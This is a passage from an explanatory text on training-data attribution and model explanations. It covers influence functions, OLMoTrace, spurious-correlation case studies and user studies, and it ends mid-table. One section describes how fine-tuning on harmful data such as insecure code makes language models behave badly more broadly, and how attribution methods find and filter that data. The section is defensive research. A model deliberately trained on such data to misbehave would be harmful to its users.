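On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. These low correlations are weaker evidence against the estimates than they appear, because retraining was an unreliable test there. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer with every image still included, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate these estimates.

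Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are often good answers to a different question. They identify three main reasons why the formula and retraining disagree:

- Retraining starts again from the beginning and may settle on a quite different network, while the formula considers only small movements from the existing one.
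- Developers usually add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and this holds the estimate even closer to the existing network.
- Developers often stop training early, so further training changes the network even if nobody removes anything.

Two other sources of error, the straight-line approximation and the shortcuts for inverting the Hessian, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target for the formula: the existing network, adjusted to fit one example less closely while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their original values. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had correlations of between −0.55 and 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, but between 0.81 and 0.99 with the new target. The rank correlation with the new target was lower for one network, at 0.52.

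Influence functions are useful for debugging because a developer looking for mislabelled examples wants to know which ones the current network depends on, and can check the labels afterwards. They are less useful to an insurer that wants to tell a customer, "Without this driver, you would have paid less." That claim depends on what a model retrained without that driver would predict, which influence functions often estimate wrongly.

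Methods that follow training also make errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, which adapts the size of each step and carries momentum from earlier ones. They corrected the formula to account for AdamW and compared its predictions with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest of three learning rates. For a larger model, Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when training took very small steps, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 when the steps were larger. Errors build up over training, so the method is least reliable for examples used early in training.

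### Does influence find the relevant text?

Retraining a language model without one sentence would usually change almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed every sentence they could find with a particular property. They trained one model on the full text and another without those sentences, and kept only the test cases that only the first model got right. They could be fairly confident that the removed sentences had taught the first model what it needed for those cases. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked those sentences among the most influential.

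The models were small, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The results varied widely with the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the relevant construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. BM25, a standard text search that scores documents by the words they share with a query, reached 100% on reflexives, but the influence methods beat it on most of the other properties. These figures come from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which requires more information than a developer usually has about an unexpected output.

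The methods were worse at tracing facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With one of the methods, about two thirds mentioned only one part. The researchers say these rankings may be partly correct, since a model can learn to guess "Paris" from how often the word appears. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on them by only about three percentage points, so the model had evidently learned much of what it needed elsewhere. If no particular sentence taught the model a fact, even a perfect method could not show the user a single source for it.

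The choice of what to measure also affects the result. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes tests on training data that contained both wrong answers and explanations that did not match their answers. Different measures of the model's behaviour were better at finding each kind of fault, and the best choice also depended on the influence method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such differences by reporting only the method that supports their claim. If a writer sought payment for a model's use of their work, each side could choose a method that ranked the training examples in its favour.

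### Finding and changing the data behind a behaviour

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by testing an intervention instead of trusting a score. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half was harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on this bad behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. The behaviour became much less common in every setting they tried. When they kept only the highest-ranked examples, it often became worse than with the full dataset.

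The researchers also found that tracing a single output can turn up training examples related to its incidental details instead of the unwanted trait. When one model gave violent advice about revenge that happened to mention identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions identified training examples about topics such as legal terms and tax relief. The researchers' own method traces a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the unwanted trait. It identified examples about criminality and conspiracy theories, and filtering with it worked better.

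On a real collection of human-written conversations, full fine-tuning raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's score for malicious behaviour, which another language model rated from 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5% of the data gave the same score for following instructions and a malice score of 0.8. The method that chose this 5% measured how strongly each example activated the unwanted direction, and it was about 20 times as fast as an influence function. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were unlike the test questions, as with mistaken solutions to maths problems.

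Removing influential training examples does not always work. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a small language model. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores had picked out common function words and odd words in harmless documents along with toxic passages. Targeting small clusters of words instead of whole documents reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

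Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found an even larger gap between scores and effects. They looked for fine-tuning examples that made four language models more or less likely to decline questions with no reliable answer. Influence scores are supposed to predict what happens when an example gains or loses weight, but deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The models declined more often when the new answers declined the question, and less often when the new answers attempted it. Training on rewritten answers would be expected to change a model, but rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the scores had identified useful examples to change even though they predicted the effects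 of reweighting poorly.

Developers also use attribution to choose data for future training. Matlin and colleagues caution that the examples that mattered most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to use next, because the model may already have learned what is in them. They want researchers to identify general properties of useful text and test them on new data against selection methods that use less computation, counting the computation needed to find the properties. Deng and colleagues found that choosing examples by their estimated effect over the next few training steps often worked as well as ranking them by their effect over the whole of training, or better.

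### Matching the words of an output

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives users a much simpler connection to the training data. It was built for the OLMo language models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish all the models' training text. When a user asks for a trace, the tool highlights parts of the model's answer that appear word for word in that text and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

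The search is fast because the developers have sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. From each starting point in an answer, the tool can find the longest passage that also appears in the training text, much like looking up a word in a dictionary. It discards matches that sit inside longer ones, and from the rest it keeps those that are long or contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and uses BM25 to rank them by relevance to the whole conversation. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds, which is fast enough to offer the tool to the public.

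A match shows that the training data contained those words. This helps someone who wants to know whether a striking phrase in a story was new, or who wants to find a web page that makes the same factual claim as the output and judge whether the page is trustworthy. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. If a thousand documents say that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, removing the one shown to the user would not change the output. The training data can also contain the same false statement as the output.

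Matches may not cover the claim a user cares about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the tool with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The tool found both pieces in the training data but did not find them joined together. A model that named the wrong contest could have produced the same first match.

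The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can closely follow a source while changing its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many files shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

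## Do explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation?

A model can rely on a spurious correlation and still be accurate on held-out data, as the discussion-group classifier that relied on message headers was. Three well-known cases involving images suggest that explanations can reveal this reliance when accuracy does not.

### Snow, photo tags and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

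They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the model classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The change is large, but the two errors were already strong clues that the model used snow, and no comparison group saw the pictures again without explanations.

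Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two accurate classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 images. In pictures of horses, a neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of an older type of model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of a competition that used these images had overlooked the tags for many years.

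Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly reduced the older model's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and concluded that the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by moving the tag.

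In the third case, several groups reported in 2020 that their models accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. The positive images came from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

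Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the models' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, differences in how patients were positioned were similar in both of their datasets, so a model could rely on them and still do well at the new hospital. This is a good reason to inspect a model even after it passes an outside test.

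Of the three groups, only Lapuschkin and colleagues first learned of their model's fault from an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had created the fault in their model themselves, and DeGrave and colleagues already had a drop in performance to investigate.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where a developer has no particular fault in mind. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

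They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check that a model relied on this signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They called this share the spurious score. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

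They then compared heatmaps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and images that contain the signal, and compares its heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the signal.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the signal and compares the spurious model's heatmaps with a normal model's. If they look alike, a developer has no reason to worry.
- The false-alarm measure takes images with the signal and makes the same comparison between models. If the heatmaps look alike, a developer could wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on the signal.

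The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for bone age. Three of the four methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave similar results. The fourth, Guided Backprop, keeps only positive contributions when calculating gradients.

| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
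|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present but largely missed the blur. Across the three tasks, the known-signal scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Guided Backprop highlighted a known tag best, but its heatmaps for untagged images looked nearly the same whether or not the model relied on the tag.

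False alarms were common. When the researchers showed tagged images to normal models, which did not rely on the tag, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal heatmap for the tag still ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it until someone removes the tag and checks whether the output changes.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. But for every method except Guided Backprop, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. The conclusion is still plausible, because the difference may not point to the tag and a developer usually has no normal model to compare with.

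They also tested TCAV, a concept method. The developer supplies images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to the model's internal representation of that concept. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. When the researchers tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

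Influence functions had a similar limit. When the test image contained the spurious signal, more of the highest-ranked training images contained it too. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class also rose, and that share is a common measure of ranking quality. A developer who relied on it could become more confident in a model that uses the spurious signal.

### Two hundred people judge the models

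Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed models for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
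|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No uninformed group clearly rejected the spurious models. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV did so, and only for visible signals.

Uninformed people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the spurious models one point lower than the normal ones, while those who saw only predictions rated them the same. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers gave that rating might well release the model. People who saw influential examples were equally unsure about both kinds of model. Only about a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, so experienced developers might have done better.

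### Why a missing signal leaves no trace

Suppose a model adds 40 points to the score for "before puberty" whenever an X-ray has a tag. If the baseline is an untagged image, a correct attribution gives the tag 40 points in a tagged X-ray. In an untagged X-ray, it gives zero to the corner where the tag would be, because that corner is the same in the baseline. The corner would also get zero if the model ignored tags, so the developer has to explain a tagged X-ray to detect the problem. The developer also has to explain the score for "before puberty", because the tag might add nothing to the scores for other classes.

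In tabular data, a column could record that a case has no tag, and comparing that case with tagged ones would give the column a negative attribution. An image has no such column, so nothing prompts the developer to think of a tag.

The other methods have the same gap, since TCAV tests only the concepts a developer thinks of, and influence functions need a test image that contains the signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a method that locates the parts of training images that influenced a prediction. The researchers planted a small patch in training images. To reveal the model's reliance on it, they pasted the patch onto test pictures of ships. The more training images had contained the patch, the more often the model mistook these ships for dogs and the more the attributions concentrated on the patch.

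A developer may still come across the signal by chance. If a fifth of horse images have a tag, ten random horse images will include at least one with a tag 89% of the time. If only 1% of images have the signal, 50 random images will include none with it about 61% of the time. So it matters which cases a developer inspects, and a pattern that affects few people is the easiest to miss.

Blur is also hard to identify from a heatmap, because it has no outline. Even a heatmap that highlighted the whole background would not show whether the model used the background's colour, texture or sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test that replaces heatmaps with "detectives", models that are each built to pick up one kind of shortcut. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found differences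 in sharpness and contrast in a widely available COVID-19 dataset but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It shows what a model could exploit, so the developer still has to check whether a given model does.

### Patterns that developers could find

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a model on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. All 15 attribution methods they tried gave the background substantial weight, and the similarity between their heatmaps and a heatmap of the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. In this study, every inspected image contained the spurious signal, and the researchers knew where to look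 for it.

Even so, the 54 people who judged dog-breed models in that study did not firmly reject the one that relied on a spurious correlation. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because of its predictions. The attributions were little help with wrong labels, because for a given training image they looked similar whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

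Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, hid objects in pictures and measured how often the model's answers changed, rather than relying on heatmaps. They used a dataset in which people had already outlined the objects. When they hid the people in pictures of tennis rackets, the model changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. In one example, a heatmap suggested that the model was not relying on the person, but the model no longer detected the racket once the person was hidden.

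They checked about 2,700 pairs of objects in this way and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. In one pair, the model had learned that a cat makes a tie less likely. To repair all 29 patterns at once, they added or removed objects in training images so that one object no longer predicted the other, then retrained the final layer. This led to modest gains, reducing the gap in detection between images with and without the second object by about 14% and the gap in false detections by about 28%.

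The improvement was much larger when the repair targeted a single pattern. A model that distinguished runways from streets relied heavily on aeroplanes. The repair raised its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks the right images above the wrong ones) from 48.9 to 83.2 on data where aeroplanes no longer helped. The method needs a list of candidate objects, so it would miss a hospital tag that nobody had outlined.

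Lapuschkin and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations can reveal something unexpected. Their method, SpRAy, groups large numbers of heatmaps by similarity so that a person can examine each group. It separated the horse pictures that the model recognised by their tags from those it recognised by the horse or by wooden hurdles. It also revealed that the neural network identified some aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square, which the researchers had not noticed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

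That success may not extend to subtler patterns. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. Once developers knew about a pattern, however, methods that used explanations to correct the model generally worked better than others. The most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data.

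### From suspicion to test

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tries to automate both finding possible spurious correlations in text data and testing whether a classifier relies on them. A language model read training texts without their labels and proposed superficial patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers used statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a label. Another language model then removed each pattern from texts while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measured how the classifier's output changed.

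They tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" was strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, but that did not show that every classifier used it. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine and one based on RoBERTa relied on six, although both were trained on the same data. In a separate test on sentiment, the method found no patterns that the model relied on. The method can miss any pattern that the first language model does not propose or cannot express as a short program.

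Explanations can help developers suspect a spurious correlation, which they then need to test. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a jay that a model mistook for a little blue heron. The explanation mentioned "wetland habitat", and most of the herons in the training data were in wetlands. A developer could reasonably suspect that the model relied on the background, and could check by putting the same jay in front of different backgrounds. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) combines the two steps by using attributions to decide which words to alter. The tests found models that relied too heavily on names and topical keywords.

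These studies mostly concern classifiers far smaller than the leading language models. Madsen and colleagues argue that attributions computed after training can also work for language models but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimizes only for prediction and does not tie the predictions to anything a person can read.

Explanations are generally more useful for checking a suspected spurious correlation than for finding one. A developer can review how the data were collected and list whatever differed between the classes, such as the hospital, the photographer or the bank branch. They can then inspect explanations for inputs that contain each difference. If an explanation highlights one, they should test whether the model relies on it by removing it from some inputs, adding it to others and making an irrelevant change of the same size as a control, as DeGrave and colleagues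 did with random patches. Without that test, they might try to fix a model that never relied on the difference or release one that does.

### Should organisations withhold these explanations?

Spurious correlations are one reason the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied kept explanations from end users. A faithful explanation can show that a model relies on a pattern that an expert would find absurd, such as treating an X-ray marker as a sign of COVID-19. A doctor or patient who sees this explanation cannot respond as a developer can, by testing the pattern, removing it from the training data or deciding that it is acceptable, as with the smile detector that relied on the mouth.

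It can be reasonable to withhold the explanation. It may be a false alarm, and a doctor might then reject a correct diagnosis because a heatmap highlighted a tag that the model ignores. Even when an explanation shows a real fault, people may not recognise it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed people a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers on a railway were in danger. Its explanations were other images that it treated as similar. If these always had the same background, the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant. Participants generally did not mind this and sometimes preferred it. Showing people a model's fault can therefore make them more confident in the model.

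But some people do recognise faults. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from two text classifiers side by side to crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning. One classifier relied on message headers, and most workers picked the other, which worked better on new web pages. Their task was easier than judging a single heatmap, since they could read the highlighted words and compare two models.

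Users are also sometimes right to trust a model less, so lost trust is not a harm in itself. If a model really diagnoses COVID-19 from the markers on an X-ray, a doctor should trust it less. The doctor cannot retrain the model but can disregard its output and order a laboratory test. A refused loan applicant might likewise have grounds to challenge a decision based on a quirk of the lender's records. People outside the organisation may be best placed to notice such a quirk.

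Having experts check explanations first, as some organisations did, can also mislead end users. If the experts pass on only the explanations that match their expectations, end users will see sensible reasons even when the model often relies on bad ones. A doctor who had seen a hundred plausible heatmaps would not know how many others the hospital's supplier had held back.

An organisation therefore has good reason to withhold an absurd-looking explanation if tests on altered data show that the model does not use the highlighted pattern, because the explanation is then wrong. If the model does use the pattern, the doctor or applicant still gets the faulty output but is less likely to notice the fault without the explanation. The organisation should then stop using the model for the affected cases until it has fixed the model, or at least warn the people who act on its output.

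## Do developers read explanations correctly, and do the methods agree?

A developer who uses an explanation to look for faults has to understand what its numbers mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this understanding in *Interpreting Interpretability* by giving data scientists a faulty dataset and watching what they noticed.

### Eleven data scientists and a faulty dataset

The researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they faced at work. They built those problems into a task using 1994 US census records and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They recruited eleven people through a technology company's internal mailing list. Five worked with SHAP plots of a model built from decision trees. The other six had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so people can read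 the model from its graphs. Everyone received a tutorial, explored the data and answered questions that pointed towards each problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Recorded education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
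| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into arbitrary 30-hour bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data that change over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

We learn little about the plots from the high score for changing data, because a data scientist can doubt a model trained on 1994 data without looking at a plot. For the four faults in the data themselves, the eleven participants had 44 chances in total to notice something, and did so 11 times. That count is generous because the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. They also named the relevant feature, such as age, in their questions, which nobody does for a developer in ordinary work.

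The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. But the study had no group working without the tools, so it cannot show whether the plots helped or hindered participants. A simple chart of how many people had each age might have revealed the missing values sooner.

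### What happened when the plots were nonsense

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They asked what the axes of each plot represented. For the plots that explained single predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. A further 23.4% only repeated the axis label, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many respondents thought the scores were the model's predictions or the real incomes of the people in the data.

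About half of the respondents saw plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than the other respondents that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations, about as willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to voice suspicions. One of them explained how education, marriage and race in the scrambled plot together indicated a high income, and said this "makes actual sense".

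Across all the groups, about two thirds of respondents gave the model a high rating for deployment. The researchers had scrambled the plots but not the model, so respondents who judged the model by its accuracy had no reason to change their rating. Respondents' confidence in the explanations also stayed steady even though the plots were scrambled, which is harder to justify.

People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort, and they were more sceptical of the model when the plots were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although the study compared two particular software packages. Respondents with more experience in machine learning also read the plots better and gave lower deployment ratings. The survey was open to anyone who rated their own experience at 3 or more out of 7, so a specialist team might do better than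 these respondents did.

### How often the methods disagree

A developer who reads a SHAP plot correctly may still find that LIME explains the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

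The interviewees did not expect different methods to give the same numbers, since the methods use different scales. They were concerned when two methods picked different top features (21 people), gave a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). One interviewee described two explanations of the same refused loan that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

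The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. On records of US defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods agreed better on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which have twenty features. For a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

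How closely the methods agreed on images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of an image. When the features were individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose KernelSHAP two thirds of the time. They chose a method that multiplies each gradient by its input in 7% of the disagreements it was involved in. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or publication date, another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition,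 and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. A method's theory can be a good reason to choose it if the theory fits the question, but a newer paper or a more intuitive chart is not evidence about what the model did.

Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanations at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to settle the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

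*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same pattern in credit scoring. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features overall, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP's list. Averaging the two lists would only produce a third ranking that neither method supports.

### Noise and data preparation

Some disagreement is random, because LIME and KernelSHAP usually work from random samples. Data preparation can also change an explanation, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Patel (2026) measured both in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

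Patel trained a model on census records, kept it fixed and explained its outputs for 120 people. Patel then gave the model rounded ages, dividing ages into three, five or ten bands in two different ways and replacing each person's age with the middle of their band. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. To measure how much the explanations varied by chance, Patel also repeated the original ones, changing only the random samples. On a common scale, LIME's attribution for age varied about five times as much between these runs as KernelSHAP's did.

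Rounding changed KernelSHAP's attribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times its own noise across the six conditions. LIME's attribution changed by more than its noise only in the two conditions with three bands. In the other four, someone comparing two single runs of LIME could not have told the effect of rounding from chance.

Rounding changed the model's predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. Yet depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP attribution for age changed by more than noise would normally explain. Most of these changes were small in absolute terms. Even in the most extreme condition, the typical change was about 5% of the total attribution, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Rounding would therefore matter little to a developer who wants a shortlist of features to investigate, but it would change the figure for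 one who needs to say how much age mattered.

This is not necessarily a fault in SHAP, because the model did receive a different age. Shapley values must add up to the change in output, so they must change when the output does. In LIME, the constant term of the linear model can absorb such a change. Patel's design cannot separate these possible reasons, and it covers only one feature of one dataset.

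Noise probably had little effect on Krishna and colleagues' comparisons. They increased the number of samples until the results settled, and they calculated the Shapley values for the defendants exactly, which takes only 128 coalitions with seven features.

### Does a heatmap depend on the model?

Methods may also disagree because some do not describe the model well. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the heatmap each time. In the other, they trained a model on shuffled labels, which it memorised, so it could only guess on new images. A heatmap that depends on what the model learned should change a lot in both tests.

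Guided Backprop's heatmaps barely changed when the researchers randomised the model. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Consistent with this, some of the same researchers later found that Guided Backprop's heatmaps for untagged X-rays looked much alike whether or not the model relied on a tag. Plain gradients passed the tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer.

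After the researchers had randomised several layers, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmap, partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. But the signs of the attributions changed so much that their correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Someone who judged the heatmap by eye could have accepted an explanation of a partly random model as genuine.

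Failing these tests does not prove that a method is useless. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that a method producing pure noise would get an excellent score, since its heatmaps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers filter out should stay unimportant. When they blurred parts of images and measured how the output changed, Guided Backprop did better than Integrated Gradients.

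Binder and colleagues still accept that a good attribution must depend on what the model learned. A developer can therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate a method, but should not use the test scores to pick the best method.

### Different quantities under one name

Two methods can both describe the model correctly and still disagree, because they compute different things. Suppose the bank's model uses only the amount of debt, and the bank refuses a loan if the estimated risk is above 35%. The table shows two possible models. The applicant has $10,000 of debt, and the reference applicant has none.

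| Debt | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 10% |
| $8,000 | 34% | 45% |
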